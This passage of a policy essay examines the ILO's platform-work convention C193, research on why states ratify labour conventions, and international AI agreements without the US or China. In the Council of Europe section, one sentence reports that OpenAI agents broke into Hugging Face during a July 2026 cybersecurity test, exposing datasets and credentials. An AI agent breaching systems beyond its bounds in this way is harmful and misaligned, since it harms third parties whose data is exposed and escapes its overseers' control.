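Employers' representatives and a few governments had sought more flexible, less prescriptive rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Indonesia's employers' association asked for an "adaptive, realistic" instrument during the first round of talks, according to a sponsored article in The Jakarta Post, *APINDO: Global framework for platform workers must be adaptive, support MSMEs* (2025). *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers* (MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu) reports that the provisions on automation were among the most heavily contested. One objection was that the ILO's mandate is to regulate labour, not technology. This is a weak argument against Article 15, because dismissing a driver is a labour matter whether a manager or a program does it. It is stronger against rules on how companies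 design their software.

Only one article of the convention might apply to the design of automated systems, and it is vague. Article 14 asks governments to take appropriate measures to ensure "responsible use" of these systems, consistent with the fundamental principles on union rights, forced labour, child labour, discrimination and safety. De Stefano calls this "decent work by design", by analogy with privacy law. But his earlier draft convention for the International Trade Union Confederation included impact assessments and detailed procedures for bargaining over algorithms, and C193 spells out neither.

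Self-employed workers also gained less on pay than employees did. Governments must ensure that platform workers who are employees receive at least any applicable minimum wage, excluding tips, and compensation for expenses in line with national law. For the self-employed, governments need only "give consideration" to similar measures. Under Article 19, the law of the place where people work should "preferably" govern their terms, so a contract could still send a data labeller's claim to a distant court. Another provision protects platforms' commercially sensitive information. Platforms will presumably try to use it to withhold what workers need to understand a decision, although De Stefano argues that the provision does not allow this.

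The employers' and workers' spokespersons settled several of these articles, including the ones on automated decisions and deactivation, in closed negotiations in the presence of the committee's chair. The EU complained that governments then received the deal as a "fait accompli", although they would have to ratify and apply the convention. The complaint was fair, but the private deal may also explain why only eight votes were cast against the convention. RIPESS (2026), a network of cooperatives and similar organisations, counted only two governments against, the United States and New Zealand. Each government has two votes, so at least four of the eight votes came from employers' or workers' delegates. Most employers from Asia and the Pacific voted in favour, according to ITUC-Asia Pacific, a regional union body. Employers bargained hard over the wording, but few tried to defeat the convention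 at the end.

The negotiators ran out of time to finish the accompanying recommendation, which would have given governments more detailed guidance. Its absence matters more than it would for an older subject, because few countries have experience deciding what counts as an adequate explanation of an algorithm's decision.

### Ratification so far

Under the ILO's usual rule, a convention comes into force twelve months after two countries have ratified it. No country appears to have ratified C193 by early December 2026. If none has, the convention cannot bind any country before December 2027. The EU said in June that its members would first analyse what changes their laws might need. In Mauritius, union leaders met the labour minister on 7 September to press for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*, a notice from a global federation of construction unions.

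MacDonald and his colleagues expect dozens of countries to ratify eventually, including many in Europe. The European countries would be the easiest to persuade, since the EU's directive already required its members to regulate platforms by 2 December 2026. The convention would change more in a country without such rules, if its government were willing to adopt them.

### Why the United States voted against it

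The American representative, Lorenzo Riboni, told delegates the United States did not support a prescriptive, binding convention for fast-changing parts of the economy. He argued that "overly rigid rules hinder innovation" and harm the workers they are supposed to help. His position fits the Labor Department's stated aim of preventing harmful regulation of platforms and AI.

Riboni had a point about binding treaties, because the ILO cannot quickly rewrite a convention and a country that ratifies one cannot easily leave it. A rule tied to the software of 2026 might make little sense by 2036. But most of C193's duties do not depend on any particular technology. For example, a company can tell a driver why it closed his account whether it used a simple formula or a large language model. The convention does not mention artificial intelligence by name, but it applies to automated systems that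 contain it, as the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform economy?* explains. Phrases such as "appropriate measures" also give governments considerable freedom, so the convention is easier to criticize as vague than as rigid.

The objection is stronger on cost. Staff who investigate appeals are expensive, and a small platform might use cruder software, or none, to avoid explaining a complicated system. Governments could reduce that burden by setting simpler procedures for small companies. Britain and India also withheld support by abstaining, but the United States was one of very few countries to oppose the convention outright.

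The American vote probably made little difference to whether the United States will ratify. The convention extends the principle of collective bargaining to self-employed platform workers, while the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) excludes independent contractors. The United States has a rule against ratifying conventions that would change its law, so this conflict alone could stop C193 before it reached the Senate.

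### One company in three places

If an American ride-hailing company's software flags a self-employed driver for suspected fake trips, closes his account and withholds $300 in fares, his rights depend mainly on where he drives.

In a country that has ratified C193 and written it into law, the company should have told the driver before his first trip that software would monitor him and could affect his access to work. He can now ask for a written explanation, and for a review involving a person of both the closed account and the missing fares. If the software relied on a faulty location record, he can ask to see and correct it. The government must also give him easy access to a fair way of resolving the dispute. The convention applies to any platform operating in the country, including one with American headquarters. If the facts show that he is really an employee, he should also receive at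 least the minimum wage.

National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) also warns American companies that some practices the convention encourages, such as structured oversight and protection against termination, may make a worker look like an employee under existing national law. A government could prevent this by specifying that compliance does not by itself create an employment relationship.

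In a country that has not ratified C193, the driver has only the rights in its national law. These may be better than the convention's, as in an EU country that applies the directive, or he may have no right to anything more than an automatic message. The ILO can still ask the government to report on why it has not ratified, but the report will not get him his $300 back.

At home, the company follows federal, state and local laws, which MacDonald and his colleagues say differ in their approach to platform work. Federal labour law gives independent contractors no general right to an explanation or a review, and the NLRA does not protect them if they organise with other drivers. Some states go further, such as Washington, which passed a law in 2022 that lets ride-hailing drivers appeal against deactivation. A driver there has at least one right like those in C193, while a driver for the same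 company in another state may have none. A 2025 Human Rights Watch survey, which Le Poidevin cites, found that American platform workers earned a median of $5.12 an hour after expenses, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

The company might use one appeals process everywhere, since it has already written the software. But it can just as easily turn the process off in countries that don't require it, which would save the wages of the people who review appeals. Foreign governments also can't pressure the company with an import ban, because taxi rides in Chicago aren't exported.

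Ride-hailing companies in one city all face the same local rules, so a government that ratifies the convention does not have to worry about losing this work to other countries. But a firm that wants 100,000 images labelled can send the job to a country with weaker protection, so for online work the convention's articles on disclosure and review may create some of the competitive pressure that the ILO's founders worried about.

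### China's vote and its own rules

China's vote for C193 created no legal obligation, and it matched the government's existing policy at home. In July 2021 the government issued guidance that food-delivery platforms should not judge riders by the strictest targets an algorithm could set, and should allow more time for deliveries. Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. They cover software that dispatches workers as well as software that chooses videos, and require companies to protect workers' pay and rest when an algorithm assigns orders. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2022), a US government body that monitors human rights there, described the algorithm rules as part of a wider campaign to make technology companies improve gig workers' conditions.

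China's labour ministry went further on 8 October, when it published draft rules for workers whom companies manage but who do not fully meet the legal test for employment, according to Xinhua's *China proposes new labor protections for gig workers* (2026). The rules would extend labour law protections to these workers and regulate companies' labour rules and algorithms. The ministry took public comments until 8 November. About 84 million people in China work in what the government calls new forms of employment, including delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. Like C193, the draft would protect people outside a normal employment relationship.

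Protection for platform workers in China still has large gaps. Most are not legally employees, so they do not get employee benefits such as pensions and unemployment insurance, according to Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor's *China Backs Landmark ILO Gig Work Convention While Continuing Crackdown on Delivery Riders*. Pilot schemes require platforms to buy injury insurance for riders on each order.

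The official union federation, the ACFTU, also aims to recruit at least 7.5 million gig workers, about one in eleven of the 84 million, and to push platforms into collective bargaining over pay, algorithms and working conditions. China Daily's *Trade unions to boost gig worker protections* (2026) reported these goals in August as part of the federation's five-year plan. On 26 November a federation official listed some early results, according to Yicai Global's *China's National Trade Union Secures New Protections for Gig Workers* (2026). Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, two of the largest delivery services, had abolished penalties for late deliveries, and the moving platform Lalamove had promised to cut its commission to about 9 per cent.

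Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers in China Need More Than Promises* (2026) argues that China should ratify and enforce the convention, and that such promises will mean little unless workers can organise for themselves. Chinese law still allows them no union outside the All-China Federation of Trade Unions (ACFTU). The Communist Party has its own department that deals with gig workers. *China steps up support for gig workers* (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026) reported that the department's spokesperson wanted them to be better protected and to take a more active part in community affairs.

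The federation's recent gains count against the strongest version of this objection. A rider who no longer loses money for a late delivery is better off, whoever negotiated the change, and a one-party state can put pressure on Meituan that an American union could not put on Uber. But the objection still applies to enforcement. Article 13 of the convention would give information about automated systems to workers' representatives, which in China means the ACFTU. If the federation accepted a platform's misleading account of how the software sets delivery times, riders would have no other union to challenge that account. They would also have little protection if the government's priorities changed.

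Ratification would be harder for China than its vote suggests. Article 3 of C193 requires a country to respect freedom of association and collective bargaining in the platform economy. China must already respect those principles under the ILO's 1998 Declaration, but ratifying C193 would make them a treaty obligation for platform work, and the Committee of Experts could examine how China met it. China has refused to ratify the main conventions on union rights and might hesitate to accept even this limited version. It could probably adopt most of C193's rules on algorithms in its own law without ratifying the convention.

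### The limits of C193 as a test for AI

C193 governs how platforms use software to manage people, but most workers do not work through platforms. A warehouse that uses similar software to rank and dismiss its regular employees generally falls outside the definition of a platform, because it does not supply their labour to customers on request.

The convention also does not restrict companies from replacing workers with AI. If a ride-hailing company gives most of its trips to driverless cars, a human driver might be entitled to a written explanation of why he has so little work. The company could meet that duty by truthfully answering that driverless cars were cheaper. Similarly, translators who lose their work on an online platform to a language model could ask about the decision but could not prevent it.

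The convention's one small connection to AI development is that it covers people who label data and moderate content online, which could raise the cost of that work in countries that ratify it. It doesn't regulate how fast companies develop more capable models, how much they test them or when they release them. A government can apply C193 to the apps operating in its own cities whatever its rivals decide, but if it slows its own AI developers, it has to consider what developers in other countries will do in the meantime.

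## Whether other states hold back when large competitors stay outside

Before a government adopts a costly standard, it has to consider how much of its competition will come from outsiders, the states that do not ratify the agreement. The ILO's founders feared that this competition would keep many governments from adopting such standards. An invented example with numbers makes their reasoning easier to test.

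Suppose a labour standard is worth $3 billion a year to a country because its workers are healthier and better paid. The country also loses sales to foreign firms that ignore the standard. This loss is $10 billion a year multiplied by those firms' share of the foreign goods that compete with the country's own. The country joins only if that share is below 30 per cent, because at 30 per cent the loss equals the gain.

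| Outsiders' share of competing output | Gain | Loss | Net result | Does the country join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (nobody else has joined) | 3 | 10 | −7 | No |
| 45% | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | No |
| 45%, with a border measure | 3 | 2.25 | +0.75 | Yes |
| 20% | 3 | 2 | +1 | Yes |

Two large outsiders with 45 per cent of competing output keep this country out even if everyone else joins. If the other countries face the same gains and losses, they stay out too. A border measure, such as a charge on imports from outsiders, might remove half of the disadvantage. The loss would then fall to 2.25 and the country would join. It would do so even if outsiders had up to 60 per cent of competing output.

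The result depends heavily on the figure of 10. If the loss were 6 times the outsiders' share, the country would lose 2.7 to the two large outsiders and would still join. The example also gives every country the same gain. In reality, some would value the standard more, and each one that joined would lower the outsiders' share for the next. The example also assumes that a country that joins applies the standard. A government that ratifies and then changes nothing loses no sales, so it has no reason to wait for others to join.

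Finally, in the example, a country that stays out gets nothing, but in practice it might win customers from the countries that joined. If those customers were worth more than 3, it would stay out even when all its rivals had joined, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The example as it stands is an assurance game, in which each country is content to keep the standard once enough others have it. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi (2011), in *Why do states commit to international labour standards?*, note that scholars disagree about which game describes labour standards better. In an assurance game, governments mainly need to convince each other that they will keep the standard, while in a prisoner's dilemma they also need some way to deter cheating.

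### Waiting for Britain

The ILO's first convention, C1 of 1919, limited working hours in industry, and its history closely resembles the example. India, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Romania and Bulgaria ratified it within three years. Ratification then stalled, although the international union federation campaigned for it through the 1920s.

Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi quote from a debate on C1 in the British House of Commons in April 1925. Thomas Shaw, who had chaired the subcommittee that drafted the convention, said that France would ratify as soon as Germany did. Belgium was willing to ratify if it could be sure that Britain, France and Germany would too. The Conservative minister of labour, Arthur Steel-Maitland, wanted the great industrial countries to ratify at the same time, as far as possible. Another Conservative, Guy Kindersley, complained that when one country ratified and another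 did not, the ILO widened the differences it was supposed to reduce.

C1 faced obstacles besides foreign competition. British employers opposed it, and so did a powerful railway workers' union. Socialist parties governed in Denmark, Norway and Sweden at various times without ratifying it. Politicians who disliked C1 for domestic reasons could also use France and Germany as an excuse. Still, the historian Antony Alcock judged that the main obstacle was states' unwillingness to ratify unless their competitors did, and that Britain was the key country. This evidence suggests that a large outsider did hold other states back from a standard that directly limited factory working hours.

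### What predicts ratification

The fundamental conventions had a different history, and several statistical studies have examined it. The first version of Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi's study covered 187 countries from 1960 to 1999 and seven conventions: C29 (forced labour), C87 (union rights), C98 (collective bargaining), C100 (equal pay), C105 (abolition of forced labour), C111 (discrimination) and C138 (minimum age for work). It used a Cox model, which estimates how the chance that a country that has not yet ratified will do so in a given year varies with its circumstances. The model accounted for income, population, democracy, legal tradition and how many countries had already ratified.

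They identified competitors by comparing what each pair of countries exported across 12 sectors. They therefore gave a recent ratification by one oil exporter more weight for another oil exporter than for a country that mainly sold food. They identified peers by counting the international organisations that both countries belonged to, on the theory that officials who meet often can persuade or embarrass each other.

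Peers mattered much more than competitors in this version. Ratification by peers made a country more likely to ratify five of the seven conventions (all except C87 and C105), while ratification by competitors mattered only for C105. The peer effects were large. If a country's peers had ratified at a rate one standard deviation above average, its estimated chance of still being outside after 40 years was about 20 per cent for C29, 40 per cent for C98 and close to zero for C100 and C111.

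The published version, *Why do states commit to international labor standards?* (2014), covers 1948 to 2009 and measures competition differently. It found strong support for the influence of both competitors and peers. When Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi repeated the analysis as a check, using export data in 17 sectors, competitors' ratifications raised a country's chance of ratifying each convention except C138. A one-point rise in their index of competitors' ratifications multiplied the chance of ratifying in a given year by about 1.6 for C87, C98, C100 and C105, by 2.3 for C111 and by nearly 3 for C29. A point on this index has no everyday meaning, so these figures cannot show how a Chinese or American ratification would have affected other countries.

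The change from one convention to six is a reason for caution because the estimated effect of competition evidently depends on how researchers measure it and which years they include. For instance, the first version's 12 sectors had no separate category for clothing, where competition over labour costs is particularly fierce, so its estimates may have left out some of that competition.

Other results in Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi's 2014 study fit the competitive explanation less well. Most countries ratified more than one of the conventions in a single year, and Botswana, Eritrea and Gambia ratified all seven at once. A government that does this is probably not calculating the exports it would lose from each standard. It may want to show what kind of state it is, and it may also want to avoid attention. The political scientist Beth Simmons has argued that a government that has not ratified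 a human rights treaty stands out to campaigners if all its neighbours have ratified, but not if they have also stayed out. If governments compare themselves with their neighbours in this way, the absence of the United States matters less to them.

Foreign examples also have an effect only if someone at home uses them. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi tested this with C100, on equal pay, using the share of women in the legislature as a rough measure of support for ratification. Among democracies, peers' ratifications had a detectable effect only where women held between about 3 and 13 per cent of the seats. They attribute this to supporters in such legislatures being strong enough to exploit foreign examples but too weak to win without them. The evidence is thin because the effect is only marginally significant and the group with the highest share of women legislators contains only nine ratifications.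 The United States was usually within that 3 to 13 per cent range until 2000, and it did not ratify.

Some countries did not wait for anyone. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi define an unconditional ratifier as a country that ratified when almost none of its competitors or peers had (the lowest 5 per cent on both measures). They found 14 such ratifications by 11 countries:

| Convention | Countries that ratified without waiting |
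|---|---|
| C29, forced labour | Argentina, Indonesia, Sri Lanka (all 1950) |
| C87, union rights | Britain, Norway, Sweden (1949); Austria, Finland, Israel, Mexico, Netherlands (1950) |
| C98, collective bargaining | Britain, Sweden (1950) |
| C111, discrimination | Israel (1959) |

Most of the countries on the list were democracies with above-average incomes. In terms of the invented example, they either valued the standard highly or expected to lose little by it. The definition partly explains the list, because when the first countries ratify a new convention, few of their rivals can have ratified yet. Still, some country had to ratify first, and Britain did so on union rights after refusing to on working hours. Perhaps British governments thought that free unions would cost exporters less than a legal limit on the working day. The Labour government of 1949 also cared more about unions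 than the Conservatives of 1925 had.

Chau and Kanbur (2001), in *The Adoption of International Labor Standards Conventions*, found signs that countries follow each other in ratifying conventions. They studied ratifications of four conventions (C98, C105, C111 and C138) by 97 countries from 1950 to 1992. They grouped countries in three ways, by main type of export, level of development and region, and counted how many members of each group had ratified. For C98 and C105, each additional ratification in a country's group made that country more likely to ratify, though by a smaller amount each time. This held for all three groupings and after allowing for the general rise in ratifications over time. They found no such effect for C111 and C138.

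In Chau and Kanbur's data, income, openness to trade, education and political freedom mostly did not predict ratification, but legal tradition did. Countries with Scandinavian legal systems were more likely to ratify, and those with socialist ones were less likely. Chau and Kanbur interpret the group effects as evidence that a standard becomes more worthwhile as more rivals adopt it. That is possible, but the three groupings overlap a good deal. Neighbours often export similar goods and have similar incomes, so the results would look much the same if countries merely copied their neighbours.

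C105 is the only convention for which Chau and Kanbur's study and both versions of Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi's find an effect of competitors. A competitive motive is also easy to believe in the case of forced labour. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi cite an earlier study which found that countries with forced labour tended to have an advantage in exporting goods that need many unskilled workers. After 1960 some newly independent governments also defended compulsory labour as a means of development, and ratifying would have meant giving it up.

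These studies test whether states follow their competitors in general, but not whether two very large competitors can keep all the others from ratifying. Chau and Kanbur count countries, so a ratification by Luxembourg has the same weight as one by Germany. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi measure how similar two countries' exports are, but not how much each country sells.

### Whether ratifying changes conduct

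A country that ratifies and does nothing has not accepted any competitive disadvantage. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because countries choose whether to ratify. Chau and Kanbur set out a simple model of that choice. Each country has a "natural" standard, *s*, which it would adopt if there were no treaty, and the convention sets a higher one, *ŝ*. Ratifying brings a fixed benefit, *B*, such as technical assistance, but makes it more costly to fall short. The net gain from ratifying is then

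*B* − *k*(*ŝ* − *s*)²

where *k* is larger if ratifying greatly increases the penalty for falling short. A country twice as far from the convention's standard bears four times the cost, so the countries that ratify will mostly be those that already come close. If they later treat workers better than other countries do, the treaty may have had nothing to do with it. When Canada ratified C138 in 2016, its labour minister assured observers that businesses would notice no difference because the country had virtually no child labour, as the political scientist Jana von Stein recounted on the website Good Authority.

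Chau and Kanbur argue that if governments could ratify a convention and ignore it without consequences, there would be no systematic pattern in who ratifies. Since they found a pattern, they conclude that ratifying countries have higher standards than they would have had otherwise. But they inferred this from their model and did not measure working conditions. Governments that copied each other for the sake of appearances would also produce a pattern.

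Self-selection may also bring some of the worst offenders into a treaty alongside the best performers. In *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, Hathaway (2007) studied UN treaties on torture, civil rights and discrimination against women in more than 160 countries. She argues that governments consider who could enforce a treaty against them at home. A democracy with a poor record has reason to stay out, because its courts, legislature and voters might hold it to its promise, while a dictatorship with an equally poor record can sign with little risk.

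Von Stein (2015), in *Making Promises, Keeping Promises*, tested a similar idea on C138, the minimum-age convention, using data on 139 countries over 30 years and correcting statistically for the fact that countries do not ratify at random. Among more democratic countries, those with a lot of child labour were less likely to ratify, but child labour fell significantly in those that did. Non-democracies ratified regardless of how much child labour they had, and ratification made no meaningful difference to the number of children at work. Von Stein cited India as a democracy that stayed out for fear of enforcement. India ratified in 2017, so that fear can evidently be overcome.

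The bleakest result comes from Peksen and Blanton (2017), who examined seven fundamental conventions between 1981 and 2011 in *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* and found that ratification went with less respect for workers' rights. According to Samwer, in *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards*, they dealt with self-selection by jointly estimating whether a country ratifies and how it treats workers, which allows for unmeasured factors that influence both. Their explanation is that governments gain the reputational and trade benefits of ratifying and then neglect the standards at home.

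That explanation is plausible for some governments, but it does not show that the treaty itself made things worse. A government criticised for its treatment of unions may ratify to deflect that criticism, as China may have done over forced labour in 2022. Ratification also brings more scrutiny, which can uncover previously unrecorded violations. Joint estimation helps with these problems only if the equations describe the decision to ratify reasonably well.

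Samwer studied 132 countries over the same years, with separate measures of law and practice, and found that the ILO's turn towards a few core principles in 1998 had not improved matters overall. But the conventions did seem to help in countries in transition, where unions and opposition parties could use a new treaty obligation to press a government that was still changing its laws.

The most recent of these studies, Ma (2025), likewise found that ratifying both union conventions improved laws but not practice. An earlier version, Ma (2024), in *Reporting Compliance*, gives the method as difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between ratifiers and non-ratifiers, such as a long tradition of strong unions. But if a new government reforms the labour code and ratifies the conventions in the same year, the method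 cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from the government's, and the reform might have happened without the treaty.

Conventions may also influence countries that never ratify them. Son's *Do international treaties have an impact only on ratifying States?* followed maternity leave in 160 countries from 1883 to 2018 and found that both ratifying and non-ratifying states expanded paid leave soon after the ILO adopted conventions on the subject. Son attributes this to governments' wish to appear legitimate, though the conventions and the national laws could both have followed a wider change in opinion. *The ripple effect*, a study of union rights since the late 1990s, similarly found that ratification by a country's peers affected its own labour standards. If Son is right, comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers understates the conventions' effect, because the conventions influenced both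 groups.

The studies are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Ratification seems to improve laws more reliably than practice, and to improve practice mainly where people inside the country can make the government keep its commitments. The United States and China fit this pattern fairly well. The United States refuses conventions that its law does not already meet, as Hathaway would expect of a country with strong courts. China ratified the forced-labour conventions in 2022 but did not end the labour transfers in Xinjiang.

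### Near-universal conventions without the United States

In 1885 German Chancellor Otto von Bismarck told parliament that Germany could not set a normal working day alone. Doing so would require an agreement that included the United States, England and every other industrial country, which he called "impossible in the world in which we live". Governments still sometimes argue that a standard is pointless unless the largest powers accept it.

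Large majorities of the ILO's members have ratified fundamental conventions that the United States has not, so the strong form of this claim, that nothing can be agreed without the largest power, is false. By late 2010, according to Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi, 174 states had ratified C29, 160 had ratified C98 and 150 had ratified C87, all without the United States or China. C100 had 168 ratifications and C111 had 169, in both cases including China but not the United States.

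In the invented example, two big outsiders were enough to leave the agreement without members. These conventions do have members, so at least one of the example's assumptions must be wrong for them. The loss from competition may have been small. *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) found no evidence that export competition had set off such a race in labour standards over nearly three decades. Governments may also have gained more than better working conditions, since some ratified to please their peers or to secure a trade agreement, as South Korea and Vietnam did. Or they may have ratified without complying. For C138, *The state of child labor protections in 193 countries* (de Guzman Chorny, Raub and colleagues, 2019) observes that there is little accountability for whether countries have passed the laws they promised.

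These explanations differ on whether the conventions restrained competition. If the losses were small, there was not much of a race to restrain, and if governments did not comply, the conventions restrained nobody. A convention restrains a race only when a country keeps to the standard at a real loss while rivals are free to undercut it, and the number of ratifications does not show how many countries did that. The democracies in Von Stein's study come closest, because they reduced child labour after ratifying C138 even though the United States had not ratified it. However, the study does not show that they lost sales by doing so, or that they would have held back if fewer rivals had joined.

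The working-hours convention remains the best evidence for the founders' fear that states would hold back if their competitors did. Every factory owner could calculate what it would cost, which is not true of most of the fundamental conventions. A ban on discrimination or a right to form unions may also raise costs, but less predictably and over a longer time, so governments can more easily accept such a standard before their competitors do.

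On 22 October 2025, Bangladesh ratified C155 and C187, on workplace safety, and C190, on violence and harassment at work (Chakma 2025, *ILO ratification demands labour reforms in Bangladesh*). Its clothing factories compete directly with China's, but it did not wait for China, which has ratified only C155, or for the United States, which has ratified none of the three. Rights groups described the decision as a long-overdue response to workers' demands. Experts warned that the government and employers would now have to reform the law and enforce it. Those steps could cost Bangladeshi exporters money.

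## AI agreements that lack the United States, China or both

Bangladesh could ratify the ILO's safety conventions without waiting for the larger powers because a safer factory protects Bangladeshi workers whatever other countries do. Some AI rules work the same way, such as a requirement that banks explain automated loan refusals. But nearly all the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models are American or Chinese, so an agreement without those two countries would cover few of these companies. The table shows where the two countries stood on the main AI agreements in late 2026.

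| Agreement | Legally binding? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Yes, once in force, on states that ratify | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| Understanding on nuclear weapons (2024) | No | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | No | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN scientific panel on AI (2026) | No | Voted against | Voted in favour |
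| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Yes, on its members | Not signed | Signed and ratified |

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024. In *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), the Council describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States helped negotiate the convention and signed it on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. By late October 2026, only one of the 21 signatories, the EU, had ratified it, according to the Dutch government treaty database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, and then a wait of at least three months,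 so it cannot enter into force before February 2027.

The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted requires governments to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks of AI systems and, "where appropriate", require testing before first use. If an algorithm refuses a family housing benefit, for example, the family should get enough information to contest the decision. For private companies, each government may apply these obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose to apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose the looser option. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treaty's treatment of public authorities and private companies partly to its origins in the Council.

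A willing American administration would find this treaty easier to ratify than most ILO conventions. The treaty lets a federal state limit its obligations to fit the division of power between its central government and its states, which the ILO does not allow. Any party may leave at any time with a little over three months' notice. Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. These concessions have not yet been enough to secure American ratification, though the treaty is only two years old and Britain, Japan and Norway have not ratified it either.

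China took no part in negotiating this convention, so it has never had the chance to sign or refuse it. Countries that did not take part can join only after the convention enters into force and all the parties agree to invite them.

Even if both countries joined, the convention would hardly affect how fast companies develop new models. It excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might matter for cybersecurity tests like the one in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach exposed internal datasets and credentials, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A government could argue that such a test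 interferes with other people's right to privacy.

### Summit statements

Government AI summits since 2023 have produced only non-binding texts. The United States and China both signed the first text, at Bletchley Park in England. In Paris in February 2025, dozens of countries, including China but not the United States, called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Their declaration, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), applied only to civilian uses.

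The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and said AI must remain free of "ideological bias". The statement imposed no regulation, so his objection makes more sense as a refusal to encourage regulation that might follow. A British spokesman complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and avoided some harder questions about national security.

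A year later the United States, China and Britain all endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The declaration describes nearly all its initiatives as voluntary, including a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks, and in most cases the governments only "take note" of them. Brookings considered the American endorsement noteworthy after the country's refusal in Paris.

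The American signature probably did not mark a change of mind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The administration could hold these views and still sign a declaration that set no rules. China gave up just as little by endorsing the declaration, and TIME reported that China was all but absent from the summit.

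### The United Nations

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, neither of which can regulate anyone. A scientific panel summarises research on AI every year. In the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and others exchange experience and try to "build common approaches", as the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, puts it.

The United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members in February 2026 and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting alongside it. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). China voted in favour, as did US allies in Europe and Asia, Newsday reported. China asked that the panel's core work include capacity-building, which means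 helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure.

The American representative also warned the UN against trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The panel's first report did neither, and its co-chairs declined to make any policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its evidence. But a shared scientific assessment can lead to regulation later, and the US government may be worried about this. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that preoccupations with risk, "such as climate or equity", become excuses for centralised control.

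The United States nevertheless attended the dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke mainly about adopting AI and promoting economic growth. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

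### China's organisation, America's partnership and Britain's proposal

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement in November.

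The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as China's response to developing countries' calls to narrow the digital divide. Its objectives include wider access to AI technology and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. It also aims to make AI safe and fair. The agreement is a treaty that creates an independent organisation headquartered in Shanghai, but none of the organisation's aims limits what a developer may do.

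No Western country signed in July. Speakers at a Brookings forum that month called the organisation "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They spoke anonymously, so their impartiality is hard to judge, but the organisation's published aims support their view. It could add commitments later, as the ILO has done.

The United States prefers looser partnerships on trade and investment. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Another 34 countries joined the United States in a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. China has joined neither. Kazakhstan signed up to both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation, so governments do not yet have to choose a side, but some speakers at the Brookings forum feared that the two groups would deepen the division.

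Britain has proposed an agreement that might include both the United States and China. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain will pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, to which both countries belong. If the compact requires disclosure and independent checks, it will be much more demanding than the New Delhi declaration.

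### Why two outsiders matter more here

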